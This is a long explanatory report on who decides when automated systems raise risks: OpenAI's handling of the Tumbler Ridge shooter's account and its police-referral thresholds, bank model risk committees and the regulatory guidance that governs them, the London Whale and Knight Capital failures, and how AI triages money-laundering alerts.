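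If Kwon is right, the decision stayed with the teams responsible for it. But in the statement Bond quotes, Kwon names someone who did not make the decision without naming the person who did. Ten months after the shooting, neither the company's published letters nor the press accounts identify who had the final say in June 2025. The company has plausible privacy and safety reasons not to publish an employee's name, but it could still state which role had the authority to decide and whether that person recorded any reasons for rejecting the recommendation.

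### What OpenAI promised Canada

O'Leary's letter, dated 26 February 2026, followed a meeting with Canadian ministers. It contained four commitments:

- to keep strengthening the criteria for referring users to the police, with help from the Canadian government and outside experts
- to set up direct points of contact with Canadian police
- to direct users in distress to local sources of help
- to get better at detecting banned users who open new accounts, and to review periodically the thresholds at which its automated systems flag possible violence

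OpenAI had already made its criteria for referring users to police more flexible. A user no longer has to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before the company can refer them. Mental health and behavioural experts help assess difficult cases. O'Leary wrote that OpenAI would refer the banned account if it discovered the account today.

She also wrote that work with the experts had begun "several months ago", which was before the shooting. When a company loosens its referral criteria, it should recheck the accounts that narrowly failed the old ones, starting with any that a reviewer had recommended referring. O'Leary did not mention a recheck, though one might have put the June conversations in front of the experts while there was still time to act.

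The published threshold hardly changed. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) states that the company notifies police when conversations indicate an "imminent and credible risk of harm to others". Under nearly the same wording, the company made no referral in June 2025, though it would supposedly make one now. Outsiders therefore can't tell from the wording where the threshold lies, and would need worked examples or statistics on which cases the company refers.

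In the process the same post describes, automated tools flag a conversation or account, and a trained reviewer reads it in context and can dismiss the case, find a violation or escalate it. Cases with signs of serious harm get a deeper investigation with structured criteria, and some of those go to the police. Users can appeal a ban, but nobody can appeal a decision not to call the police, because the people who might be in danger don't know that OpenAI is making one. Any challenge to that decision therefore has to come from inside the company or from an outside body with access to the cases.

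### Should companies report more users?

The case for a lower threshold is that a missed attacker can kill people, and a company sees only part of what an attacker does. Van Rootselaar had also allegedly simulated a mass shooting on the gaming platform Roblox. Neither OpenAI nor Roblox could easily connect her activity on the two platforms, but police who heard from both companies might have. Police can also check whether someone has access to guns, which a chatbot company can't. On this view, OpenAI shouldn't have to be confident that an attack is coming before it asks police to look into it.

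However, people write about violence for many innocent reasons, such as drafting a novel, studying history, or expressing fear or anger they will never act on. Bruno (2026) argues in *Who Will Make Online Safety More Than A Promise?* that a blanket duty to report every disturbing conversation would threaten privacy and overwhelm the police, but he also objects to a private reporting threshold that nobody can examine. After a false report, armed officers at the door can frighten an innocent family, and a visit to someone in a mental health crisis can end in injury. Some users would also stop confiding in the chatbot, so it could no longer steer them towards help.

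Attackers are so rare that even a carefully set lower threshold for calling the police would mostly catch innocent people. In an invented example, a company has 100 million users, of whom 100 are planning an attack. With a strict threshold, the company refers 40 of the 100 to the police, along with 400 innocent users, so about one referral in 11 is correct. With a lower threshold, it refers 60 of the 100 and 6,000 innocent users, so about one in 101 is correct. The lower threshold lets the company report 20 more people who are planning an attack, but it also adds 5,600 false reports.

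Whether that is worthwhile depends mainly on what the police do next. If they could stop one in ten of those 20 people, the lower threshold would prevent two attacks, with 2,800 false reports for each one. Many people would accept that if a false report led to a database check and perhaps a phone call, but they might reasonably refuse if it led to an armed visit. A company and the police could agree on two kinds of referral, an urgent one for imminent danger and a slower one to a specialist team that includes mental health workers. The company could then report a case like Van Rootselaar's without presenting it as an emergency.

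Nobody knows whether a report in June 2025 would have prevented the shooting. The police might have had no grounds to act on the conversations, or might have visited once and closed the file. This uncertainty doesn't excuse the missing referral, but it means one case can't establish the right referral threshold for hundreds of millions of users.

In a recent case, OpenAI told the FBI about a 25-year-old man who had described to ChatGPT how he would kidnap, rape and kill his former girlfriend, and a court later gave him eight years' probation, according to bzh.life's *Потенційний вбивця викрив себе у розмовах із ChatGPT про власну колишню дівчину*, citing the German newspaper Bild. The case suggests that referrals can protect people. But the man had threatened a specific woman in detail, so it is weak evidence for reporting vaguer conversations.

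Staff disagreement might be a better trigger than a lower threshold for everyone. If a trained investigator recommends a referral and a manager refuses, the company could require the manager to give written reasons. It could also require a second reviewer from outside that management chain to read the conversations without knowing what the first two concluded. If disagreement remained, the case could go to the police as a non-urgent referral. This would add few referrals, because it applies only when a trained investigator has already read the conversations and seen a danger. If the reports about June 2025 are accurate, it would have applied to Van Rootselaar's account.

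### What outsiders can check

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement in the third quarter of 2026, as Constantin (2026) reported in *ChatGPT teen safety*. That is about two a day worldwide. The company supplied the figure without a breakdown by country or outcome, or an earlier figure for comparison, as Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Says 200+ Referrals, Adds Teen Weapons Limits* (2026) pointed out. The number could reflect a much lower threshold for referral than in 2025, or no change at all.

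OpenAI made 126,597 reports of child sexual abuse material in the first half of 2026, according to its *Trust & transparency*, or roughly 300 for every violence referral over the same length of time. The comparison is loose, since an abusive image is often easier to identify than an intention. But US law requires companies to report such material when they learn of it, and the reports go to a national clearing house. A Wall Street Journal investigation, described in IBTimes UK's *OpenAI and Other AI Chatbots Answered Pathogen and Poison Queries*, found that the law generally lets companies decide whether to report violent threats.

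OpenAI plans to publish its first Community Safety Report in early 2027, covering the second half of 2026, and to update it every six months. A useful report would state how many flagged accounts investigators reviewed, how often they recommended a referral, how often someone overruled them, and what the police found. The number of referrals alone can't show whether the company is missing threats or sending police to innocent people. According to Brinsa (2026), in *Claude Can't Report You, but Someone at Anthropic Can*, Anthropic reported two users to police within six weeks without having published a threshold for doing so.

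Canada's government introduced Bill C-34 on 10 June 2026. It would create a Digital Safety Commission and require chatbot companies to reduce the risk of harmful content, publish safety plans and have protocols for conversations about suicide, self-harm or violence. The law firm Osler thinks ChatGPT clearly meets four of the five parts of the bill's definition of a chatbot service. The fifth, according to Osler's *When Does An AI Chatbot Assistant Become A Regulated Chatbot?*, is that the service is capable of being used to simulate a lasting human-like relationship. The word "capable" makes that part broad.

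The duties described in CityNews' *Parliament to address AI safety, Carney says after Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT reports* (2026) do not include telling the police about a dangerous user. British Columbia's premier, David Eby, had asked for a national threshold for such reports. His attorney general, Niki Sharma, welcomed the online safety bill but said it fell short of what the province wanted, according to The Canadian Press' *B.C. welcomes online safety bill, despite shortfalls, AG Niki Sharma says* (2026). She later also asked for changes to the Criminal Code. Robert Diab, a law professor at Thompson Rivers University, thinks those changes are unnecessary because existing offences and the bill's new duties would be enough for prosecutors. The bill had not passed second reading by late September, according to Western Standard's *Marc Miller says online safety bill raises ‘fine line’ over legitimate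 discussion*.

British Columbia's privacy commissioner asked OpenAI in February for details of its policies and its chatbot's interactions with Van Rootselaar. The office opened an investigation in June after the company did not comply, and in September ordered it to produce the information. OpenAI is challenging the order in court, according to The Canadian Press' *OpenAI challenging B.C. privacy order for details of Tumbler Ridge shooting* (2026). The investigation concerns how ChatGPT used personal information and whether its replies could influence behaviour, so even a full answer might not explain OpenAI's decision about whether to call the police.

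By November 2026 OpenAI faced 41 lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge shooting, including claims by the province and the local school district. Eby blamed OpenAI for the September lawsuits, saying it had walked away from mediation, according to The Canadian Press' *Eby blames OpenAI for new Tumbler Ridge lawsuits* (2026). The company has asked a federal judge in California to dismiss the cases. It argues that it had no duty to warn the police, that the First Amendment protects chatbot conversations, and that the duty to protect third parties invoked by one plaintiff applies to licensed psychotherapists, not chatbot companies. It also notes that none of more than 10,000 messages mentioned the school, according to Infobae's *OpenAI pidió a un juez que desestime 41 demandas por el tiroteo* (2026). That point helps OpenAI less than it might seem to, because the company's own revised criteria don't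 require a user to name a target.

If courts ruled that companies have a duty to warn, companies would have a strong reason to report too much, because they could be sued over a missed attacker but usually not over a false report. If courts found no such duty, each company would set its own threshold for reporting unless lawmakers set one.

OpenAI also wants the cases heard in British Columbia. The province objects that the most important evidence, including the chat logs and the company's internal review records, is in the United States, as Capriel (2026) reported in *British Columbia Says OpenAI Shooting Suit Must Stay In US*. The judge has scheduled a hearing for 17 December 2026 on where the cases should be heard. If they go ahead in either country, the review records could show who rejected the recommendation in June 2025, and why.

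## What do risk committees decide about AI in lending and trading?

A bank that uses a model to approve or refuse thousands of loans has to decide whether to use the model, for which customers, and when to stop. At many large banks, a model risk committee makes these decisions. Its members are usually senior people from risk management, the lending business, finance and compliance. They typically meet every month or quarter, which gives them time to study the evidence, but a model can do a lot of damage between meetings.

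### How a credit model reaches the committee

The process starts with the model owner, usually an executive in the lending business who is responsible for the model's performance. In a hypothetical example, the owner wants a machine-learning model to decide on $20,000 personal loans. Developers build it to predict each applicant's probability of default and test it on past loans that weren't used to train it. The owner then adds it to the bank's model inventory, with a statement of its purpose.

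Next, validators who didn't build the model and don't work for its owner look for where it fails. They examine the design and the data, and compare the model's predictions with what borrowers did. On 10,000 past loans, the model predicted 400 defaults and there were 445. Although that total looks tolerable, all 45 extra defaults came from the 1,500 self-employed borrowers. The model expected 60 of them (4%) to default and 105 (7%) did, a gap that is very unlikely to be due to chance.

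The owner may reply that the old loans date from a bad year for small businesses. The committee should see the disagreement before it is settled, with both sides' evidence. If the owner and the validators agree on milder wording beforehand, the members will approve the model without learning that anyone doubted it.

Bank regulators call the validators' part in this "effective challenge". The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) defines it as critical analysis by objective experts who can bring about changes. That requires expertise, independence, and enough standing and influence to be heeded. Standing is the easiest to neglect because it doesn't appear on a validator's CV or an organisation chart. A bank can test for it by counting how often validators' objections have delayed or changed a model that the business wanted.

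### Approve, limit, adjust or suspend

The committee has four main options, which would affect the self-employed applicants differently.

| Decision | Who or what decides on self-employed applicants | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Approve as it is | The model | The bank underestimates their risk |
| Limit | A human underwriter | Slower, and the underwriter also makes mistakes |
| Add a manual overlay | The model, with its prediction multiplied by 1.75 | One correction for very different people |
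| Suspend | The previous model, for all applicants | Everyone else loses a model that works for them |

A manual overlay is a correction that people apply to a model's output without rebuilding the model. Here, the overlay multiplies a self-employed applicant's predicted probability of default by 1.75, which is 7% divided by 4%. Suppose the bank loses $12,000 when a borrower defaults and earns $700 on the average loan before counting defaults. It can expect a profit on applicants whose probability of default is below 700 ÷ 12,000, or about 5.8%. With the overlay, a self-employed applicant has to score below about 3.3%, because 3.3% × 1.75 is about 5.8%. For a self-employed applicant whom the model scores at 4%, the overlay turns an expected profit of $220 into an expected loss of $140, so the bank refuses the loan.

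That may be right on average, but it treats a dentist with 20 years of steady income like someone who started delivering parcels last month. It could also be unlawful if self-employment is closely linked to a characteristic such as national origin, so a lawyer should review the overlay. The lender must also be able to give refused applicants its actual reasons, including the overlay. The committee should give each overlay an expiry date. Otherwise overlays accumulate, and after a few years the bank is using a system quite different from the model its validators tested.

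To suspend a lending model and keep making loans, a bank needs something to replace the model. If it has dismantled its old model and has no spare underwriters, suspending the new one means stopping the loans altogether, which the risk committee will be very reluctant to do. The committee may then have no practical power to suspend the model, even though it has the formal authority. It should therefore ask what would replace a model before approving it, and keep that replacement in working order.

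Sometimes a committee has to decide whether to approve a model before validation is finished. US regulators accept this for an urgent business need, with tighter limits on the model's use or closer monitoring. A sensible committee would set an expiry date for such an approval, so that the model's owner has to come back with the missing tests.

### The credit committee has a different job

A credit committee handles case escalation, such as deciding whether to make one large loan, while the model risk committee handles system escalation. If a hotel chain asks for $40 million, the credit committee may see a model's rating of the company along with its accounts, its collateral and the banker's opinion of its managers. The committee can approve or refuse the loan against the model's rating.

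The credit committee and the model risk committee can't easily do each other's work. The credit committee doesn't have the data to tell whether the model is generally wrong about hotels, and the model risk committee has no reason to know this particular chain. But if the credit committee rejects the model's rating for eight hotels in a row, either the model may be faulty or the committee may be too favorable toward hotels. The bank should count these disagreements and report them to the model risk committee, which can order a test to find out which.

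### What American regulators have asked for since April 2026

The Federal Reserve, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) issued joint guidance on 17 April 2026. The guidance, which the Federal Reserve calls SR 26-2, replaced SR 11-7, which large American banks had built their model committees around since 2011. On the same day, the OCC withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit scoring models and a handbook booklet for examiners, according to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026).

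SR 26-2 does not mention committees. The agencies let each bank decide how to organise its work on models, but ask it to identify who is responsible for each stage of a model's life. They recommend matching the effort to the model's materiality, which depends on its exposure and purpose. Exposure is how significant the model's output is to the bank's decisions, for example because it affects a large portfolio. As for purpose, a model that helps the bank meet a regulatory requirement or manage its financial risks generally ranks higher. If a bank judges a model immaterial, it may only need to list it, monitor it and watch for changes that could make it material.

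This definition is mainly about the bank. A model that handles $300 overdrafts could have little exposure because the sums are tiny compared with the mortgage book, even though a wrong refusal might leave a customer unable to pay rent. A bank can and should include customer harm in its own definition, but SR 26-2 contains no clear instruction to do so.

The definition of a model covers complex quantitative methods that apply statistical, economic or financial theories, but excludes simple arithmetic and fixed rules with no such theory behind them. It would probably have excluded Robodebt's averaging.

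The guidance is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets, though it may matter to smaller banks that rely heavily on complex models. Even for the largest banks, the Federal Reserve states that "non-compliance with this guidance will not result in supervisory criticism". The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) says that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. The difference is probably small, because a footnote to the joint text says supervisors may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices that result from poor management of model risk.

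SR 26-2 is weaker on decision rights than its predecessor, SR 11-7, which said that the staff who control model risk should have the authority to restrict how the business uses a model. SR 26-2 lists limits on use as one possible control and says that people who challenge models should have enough influence to bring about change, but it doesn't give anyone the authority to impose a limit. A bank could therefore remove that authority from its policies and still follow the guidance.

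### Generative AI and the promised request for information

The agencies excluded generative and agentic AI from SR 26-2 because these models are "novel and rapidly evolving". SR 26-2 therefore applies to the personal loan model if it is an ordinary machine-learning model, but not if it is a language model that reads applications and recommends a decision. The agencies still expect a bank's own risk management to determine suitable controls for the excluded models.

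In April the OCC said that the three agencies would "in the near future" publish a request for information, a formal invitation to comment, on banks' use of AI. They apparently haven't published it. In June they were still planning to issue it, according to CNA's *US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, and the OCC's *2026 Bulletins* (2026), which lists the agency's announcements up to 13 November, doesn't include it. FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow* describes a different request, which the FDIC has published, about how it examines banks' information technology.

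The OCC gave its examiners a framework for generative and agentic AI on 4 November. The OCC calls the technology "Super Intelligence", the term federal agencies now use for AI in general, including ordinary AI. OCC (2026) suggests that a bank's controls could become stricter as the possible consequences of a failure grow, however sophisticated the technology is. A simple rules-based agent that can start transactions might be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents.

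The OCC's framework is a better starting point than the materiality test in SR 26-2 because it pays more attention to what an AI system can do and whom it can affect. According to the law firm Mayer Brown's *The OCC’s Supervisory Framework For “Super Intelligence”* (2026), it covers harm to customers and markets as well as to the bank. Its illustrative four-tier scale is based partly on how reversible a decision is and how much autonomy the system has. The OCC's examples put real-time credit decisions in the top tier and AI-assisted underwriting in the second, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The same language model could therefore move up a tier if the bank removes the human underwriter.

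A committee would also have to approve this kind of system differently. The National Law Review's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Banks’ Use of “Super Intelligence”* (2026) explains that ordinary validation may not be enough when the same prompt can produce different outputs, or when an outside company keeps changing the underlying model. An approval should name the version the validators tested, and the bank's contract should require the vendor to announce changes early enough for a retest. The committee can approve a narrow purpose and treat anything beyond it as a breach. Mayer Brown quotes the OCC's suggestion that activity outside the approved purpose may count as a control failure even when the result looks reasonable.

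The framework creates no new requirements, and the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. A departure from it isn't enough on its own to justify a "matter requiring attention", an examiner's formal notice telling a bank to fix something, according to Crowell & Moring's *OCC’s AI Examiner Framework* (2026).

### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have drawn the boundary differently. Britain's Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), part of the Bank of England, set out its model risk principles in supervisory statement SS1/23. Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions published Guideline E-23 in September 2025, and the Monetary Authority of Singapore consulted on AI risk guidelines two months later.

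| Guidance | Status | Who it covers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| US, SR 26-2 | Issued April 2026, not enforceable | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded |
| UK, SS1/23 | In effect since May 2024 | Banks and similar firms with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Included if it fits a broad definition of a model |
| Canada, E-23 | Final, takes effect on 1 May 2027 | All federally regulated financial institutions, including insurers | Included |
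| Singapore, AI risk guidelines | Proposed November 2025, with a 12-month transition after the final version | All financial institutions | Included, along with AI agents |

The British definition of a model is broader mainly because it allows qualitative output, whereas SR 26-2 requires quantitative estimates. A written recommendation to refuse a loan could count under the British definition even if it contains no number.

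SS1/23 is also the most useful of the four for a committee that has to stop a model from being used. The PRA expects a bank to make one senior manager accountable for the whole framework. It also expects procedures for restricting a model's use, independently reviewing manual adjustments, and escalating exceptions. A bank can meet these principles in many ways, but someone has to have the authority to restrict a model.

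Singapore's proposal would have firms judge each use of AI by its impact, its complexity and how much they rely on it. The American definition of materiality does not list reliance separately, but the White House memorandum on federal AI includes a similar test of whether an output is a principal basis for a decision. To measure reliance, a bank would have to find out what its underwriters do with a recommendation, which is useful to know even if the rules don't require it.

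### How much should regulators prescribe?

Banks had complained about the old guidance for years. The Consumer Bankers Association (2025), which lobbies for retail banks, supported its principles but argued that supervisors interpreted them inconsistently and that the resulting uncertainty slowed the adoption of AI. Regulators now partly agree, at least about their separate guidance on outside vendors. When they proposed a new version in September 2026, they said that banks had often read the 2023 version as prescriptive and applied heavy oversight to every vendor regardless of risk, according to The Paypers' *US agencies propose third-party risk guidance* (2026). Model teams that have to document trivial spreadsheets have less time to review the models that decide on mortgages.

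Another possible reason the agencies left out generative AI is that it changes too fast for any fixed framework, as the American Banker opinion piece *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction* suggests. A detailed rule about language models from 2023 would look dated now. But Harker (2026), a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argued in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* that examiners already have some of the tools they need.

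Critics answer that bankers now have to work out the hardest part, agentic AI, by themselves, as American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered* (2026) describes. Examiners are asking about it anyway. Reuters reported in June that they wanted to know whether banks had "kill switches", and by October they were asking how banks limit, monitor and shut down AI agents, according to Khaleej Times' *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (2026). A bank that gets the same question at every examination will reasonably treat it as an expectation, even though it isn't written down anywhere and a competitor with a different examiner may be getting different questions. Banks complained about the same inconsistency before. The OCC's November framework reduces the problem for OCC-supervised banks, because they can see what examiners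 might ask.

A more serious objection is that examiners may find it harder to act on a weakness once they find it. The footnote in SR 26-2 preserves action against unsafe or unsound practices, but in August the OCC and the FDIC adopted a rule defining them. The OCC also revised its enforcement manual to emphasise material financial risks more, according to The Paypers' *OCC revises bank enforcement and supervision policies*. Elizabeth Warren, the top Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, asked regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to criticise banks. Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks* reports her warning that these policies could obstruct oversight of AI-related threats.

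Her letter was mostly about cybersecurity, but the worry applies to lending too. A model that wrongly refuses 5,000 creditworthy people costs a large bank very little, so it may never become a material financial risk. Consumer and anti-discrimination law could still apply, but only if someone finds a violation, and the refused applicants usually won't know that the model was at fault.

Regulators should be flexible about methods. They shouldn't tell banks which statistical test to run on a language model, or require a full validation of every small tool. The case for flexibility is much weaker for rules about who can stop a model, because those rules don't depend on the technology and won't be out of date in a year. British regulators leave the methods open and still expect a bank to assign that authority.

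### JPMorgan's London Whale

Risk committees also have to use their authority. In 2012 the Chief Investment Office (CIO) of JPMorgan Chase lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether companies can pay their debts. One of its traders was known as the London Whale because his positions were so large. *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), a report by the US Senate's Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations, describes the losses, and the bank's own task force published a report the same year. The way the warnings failed is very relevant to AI, although neither the trading nor the models involved what anyone would now call AI.

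The bank limited its value at risk (VaR), an estimate of the daily loss it should exceed on only about one trading day in 20. In January 2012, CIO's growing positions pushed the whole bank over its limit of $125 million for four days running. The warning went to the operating committee, a group of the bank's most senior executives, as the procedure required. The chief executive, Jamie Dimon, and the chief risk officer, John Hogan, then approved a temporary limit of $140 million until 31 January. They had been told that CIO would soon have a new model that produced a lower VaR.

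The bank's Model Review Group approved the new model on 30 January, one day before the temporary limit expired. CIO's reported VaR fell from $132 million to $66 million, although its positions hadn't become any safer.

At least part of that fall was a mistake. To measure how much a rate had moved, the model's developer meant to divide the change by the average of the old and new rates. The spreadsheet divided it by their sum:

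*intended: (new − old) ÷ [(new + old) ÷ 2]*

*calculated: (new − old) ÷ (new + old)*

If a rate rises from 100 to 110, the intended formula gives about 9.5% and the spreadsheet's formula gives about 4.8%. The spreadsheet's result is always half the intended one, so the mistake halved the model's estimate of market volatility wherever it applied.

The reviewers had noticed that staff ran the model by copying data between spreadsheets by hand, but they approved it after CIO promised to automate the process. The task force found some evidence that pressure from CIO had made the reviewers hurry and overlook flaws. The bank had arranged for expertise and independence, since the reviewers knew about models and worked outside the trading unit, but they seem to have lacked the standing to let the deadline pass.

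Other measures still showed high risk. CIO breached its risk limits more than 330 times from January to April, and by mid-April one measure of its sensitivity to credit markets was more than 1,000% over its limit. Managers disputed the measures, raised the limits or let the breaches continue. The portfolio's net size grew from $51 billion at the end of 2011 to $157 billion in March, before the head of CIO ordered the traders to stop trading on 23 March. In May the bank went back to the old VaR model and restated CIO's average VaR for the first quarter from $67 million to $129 million.

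SR 11-7, the stricter American guidance, was almost ten months old when the reviewers approved the new model, which suggests that restoring the old text would not be enough. A rule inside the bank would probably have helped more. When a new model would end a breach, the bank should run it beside the old one and keep the old figure in force until validators can explain the difference. A breach should also have a default consequence, such as requiring traders to reduce their positions within a few days unless the chief risk officer gives written reasons for an exception. At JPMorgan, the traders could carry on if nobody acted.

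### Knight Capital

JPMorgan's executives had more than two months to act, but Knight Capital, a large American stockbroker, had 45 minutes, which was too little time for any committee to meet. The details of Knight's case come from an October 2013 order by the SEC, the US markets regulator.

Knight had written new code for the router that sent its orders to stock exchanges, and planned to start using it on 1 August 2012. A technician copied the code to seven of the router's servers but missed the eighth, and no second person checked. The new code reused a switch that had once turned on Power Peg, a function Knight had stopped using in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the switch still turned on Power Peg.

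Power Peg split a customer's order into smaller ones and was meant to stop once it had bought or sold enough. But in 2005 Knight had moved the code that counted completed trades and had not retested Power Peg, so it now sent orders without stopping.

At about 8:01 that morning, Knight's systems began sending automated e-mails to a group of staff. They sent 97 before the market opened at 9:30, which referred to the router and included the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight hadn't designed these messages as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them when they arrived. The firm had a warning almost an hour and a half before the first bad trade, but no set trigger for acting on it and nobody responsible for responding.

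Once trading began, the router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Engineers looked for the cause while the system was still trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers where it worked, which started Power Peg on those servers as well. Knight lost more than $460 million, or over $10 million a minute.

A model risk committee would probably never have reviewed this router, because it followed fixed rules and so wouldn't count as a model under SR 26-2, even if Knight had been a bank. The OCC's newer warning about simple agents that can start transactions fits the router much better. Firms that add AI agents to their trading systems may concentrate on the agents and overlook the old software that carries out their orders.

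### Halts that nobody has to approve

When trading losses can mount by the minute, the risk committee has to decide beforehand when trading should stop. It can pre-authorise software to halt trading under conditions it chooses. This kind of halt stops only the firm's own orders, while an exchange's halt stops trading in a stock or a whole market for everyone.

In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, Rule 15c3-5, requires brokers with direct access to an exchange to have controls that block certain orders before they arrive. The controls must stop orders that would take the firm past credit or capital limits it has set in advance, and orders that look mistaken because of their price or size or because they repeat earlier ones. The chief executive must certify every year that the controls comply. Knight was already subject to this rule and paid $12 million in the SEC's first case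 under it. The account where its unwanted positions accumulated had a $2 million limit, but the limit was not connected to the router, and the positions reached about $6.65 billion.

The EU's rules are more specific about stopping trading. Under Commission Delegated Regulation 2017/589, a firm that trades by algorithm must be able to cancel all its outstanding orders immediately, which the regulation calls "kill functionality". Compliance staff must have access to it or be in contact at all times with someone who does. Alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. If a strategy repeats itself more than a set number of times, the system must switch itself off until a designated staff member turns it back on. Knight needed a control much like this one. These rules apply to trading algorithms of any kind, including AI systems.

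Choosing the threshold means weighing the cost of false alarms against the cost of slow responses. At Knight's rate of loss, a firm would lose about $10 million if trading halted automatically after one minute, and about $200 million if the halt waited 20 minutes for a group of executives. If a false alarm costs $200,000 in lost business (an invented figure), the $190 million difference would cover 950 false alarms. Real failures are rare and usually cause losses more slowly than Knight's did, but the firm could still justify quite a sensitive threshold.

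Halting trading software can leave a firm exposed if it has bought shares but not yet sold the matching futures. The committee should therefore decide in advance which orders may still go out during a halt, such as those a trader enters by hand to reduce a position. It should also set the halt to trigger on orders and losses, since Knight's router was technically working normally. According to the National Law Review, the OCC's framework addresses a similar concern by suggesting circuit breakers, rate limits and ways to suspend an AI agent that runs smoothly while doing harm.

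The same idea works for lending, where it seems to get less attention. A lender whose model approves 500 loans of $20,000 a day will lend $300 million in the 30 days between two committee meetings, and most of the bad loans won't have missed a payment by then. But the lender can see within hours that approvals have doubled, or that an unusual share are going to self-employed applicants. The committee could authorise the software to send all further applications to underwriters when either happens.

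Somebody then has to decide when to switch the system back on. The team that runs it loses money while it is off, and will often be the first to find an explanation that sounds good enough. After a minor halt, a named risk officer could approve the restart. After a halt that caused real losses, the validators should confirm they have found the cause before anyone restarts the system, even if the committee has to meet that evening.

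## Who decides when AI flags possible money laundering or a sanctions breach?

A bank that suspects a customer of laundering money may have to report her to the government, and it must keep the report secret from her. Unlike a rejected loan applicant, who must be told why she was turned down, the customer doesn't know about the report and can't correct a mistake in it, so the bank's own staff have to catch it.

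### One alert, from software to report

Suppose a caterer in Ohio deposits $9,400, $9,200 and $9,600 in cash on three consecutive days, then sends $27,000 abroad. US banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, and splitting deposits to avoid that report is a crime called structuring. Her bank's monitoring software raises an alert.

The first analyst can close the alert or pass it on. The Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN, 2025), the US Treasury office that collects reports of suspicious activity, clarified with the federal bank regulators that deposits just under $10,000 do not by themselves require such a report. The bank must also know, suspect or have reason to suspect that the customer is evading the $10,000 reporting rule. A caterer may have had three good days, but the transfer abroad doesn't fit her usual business, so the analyst passes the alert to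 a senior investigator.

The investigator looks at perhaps a year of transactions, finds out who received the $27,000, and recommends what to do. The decision usually belongs to the Bank Secrecy Act (BSA) officer, who runs the bank's anti-money-laundering programme, or to a deputy or committee acting for her. If the decision is to report, the bank files a suspicious activity report (SAR), which police and other agencies can search.

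A bank has 30 days to file a report after it first detects facts that may justify one, or 60 if it can't identify a suspect. According to the manual that federal bank examiners use, the period starts when the bank's review gives it reason to suspect something, not necessarily when the alert appears, and the review should be prompt. An alert could sit in a backlog for weeks before the 30 days begin, so a bank needs its own deadline for the initial review. If laundering is still going on, the bank must also phone the police immediately.

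FinCEN encourages banks to document why the officer decided not to report, but doesn't require it. It considers a short statement enough in most cases.

The best-known figures on alerts are from 2017. The Bank Policy Institute, which lobbies for large American banks, surveyed 19 institutions and found that they reviewed about 16 million alerts that year and filed about 640,000 SARs. That is roughly one report for every 25 alerts, although one report can cover several alerts. The institute wanted lighter rules, so it had a reason to emphasise wasted work. Banks that tracked responses from law enforcement received one for a median of 4% of their reports, but law enforcement can use a report without telling the bank.

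### Whose duty is it to report?

In the United States, the bank has the duty to report suspicious activity, but its officers can still be penalized for their own conduct. In 2017 Thomas Haider, a former chief compliance officer of the money transfer company MoneyGram, paid $250,000 and accepted a three-year ban from compliance work at money transfer companies. The government had accused him of failing to cut off outlets he knew were linked to fraud.

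In Britain, part of the duty to report is personal. Under the Proceeds of Crime Act 2002, bank staff who suspect laundering must tell the bank's nominated officer. If what they tell her gives her reasonable grounds for suspicion, she must report it to the National Crime Agency as soon as practicable. Failing to do so without a reasonable excuse is a crime that carries up to five years in prison. She must report even if the chief executive tells her to drop the matter.

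A British court may also ask what the officer really thought. HSBC's private bank delayed several transfers by a customer, Jayesh Shah, while it sought the authorities' consent, and he claimed that the delays had cost him more than $300 million. The Court of Appeal ruled in 2010 that the bank would have to prove at trial that it had suspected him. HSBC won in 2012 after its reporting officer gave evidence. Suspicion requires only a possibility that is more than fanciful, but the officer still had to testify that he had suspected Shah.

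An AI agent that closes alerts weakens this arrangement. If no employee reads an alert, nobody tells the nominated officer about it, and she probably has no personal duty to report that customer. She may still have to answer to the Financial Conduct Authority, the British regulator, for letting the agent close alerts. An American bank would struggle to argue that it had no reason to suspect the caterer because only its software had read her file. In both countries, a bank should name the person who approves the rules for when an agent may close an alert.

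### What the customer can find out

US law prohibits a bank from disclosing a suspicious activity report (SAR) or any information that would reveal its existence. According to the National Law Review's *Federal Agencies Clarify What Banks May Tell Customers and Other Third Parties*, disclosure could tip off suspects, compromise investigations, endanger the people who file reports and discourage banks from filing. The law also generally protects the bank from civil lawsuits over its reports. In Britain, tipping off a customer can lead to two years in prison.

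The secrecy rule covers less than many banks have assumed. In September 2026, FinCEN and the bank regulators said that banks may discuss the underlying transactions with a customer, even if she could guess from the conversation that a report exists. The investigator could ask the caterer about the $27,000 and learn that it paid for an Italian oven. The statement is directed at banks, so casinos and money transfer companies, which have their own secrecy rules, may stay more cautious.

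That question helps only if the investigator asks it before the bank files its report. The caterer can't see what the bank wrote about her, so someone who had no part in the original decision should recheck a sample of filed reports as well as closed alerts.

### What AI does with an alert

A bank can use AI to rank alerts, close them or draft the report. Ranking an alert low has the same effect as closing it if investigators never reach the bottom of the queue, even though ranking looks the least risky of the three because a person is supposed to read every alert.

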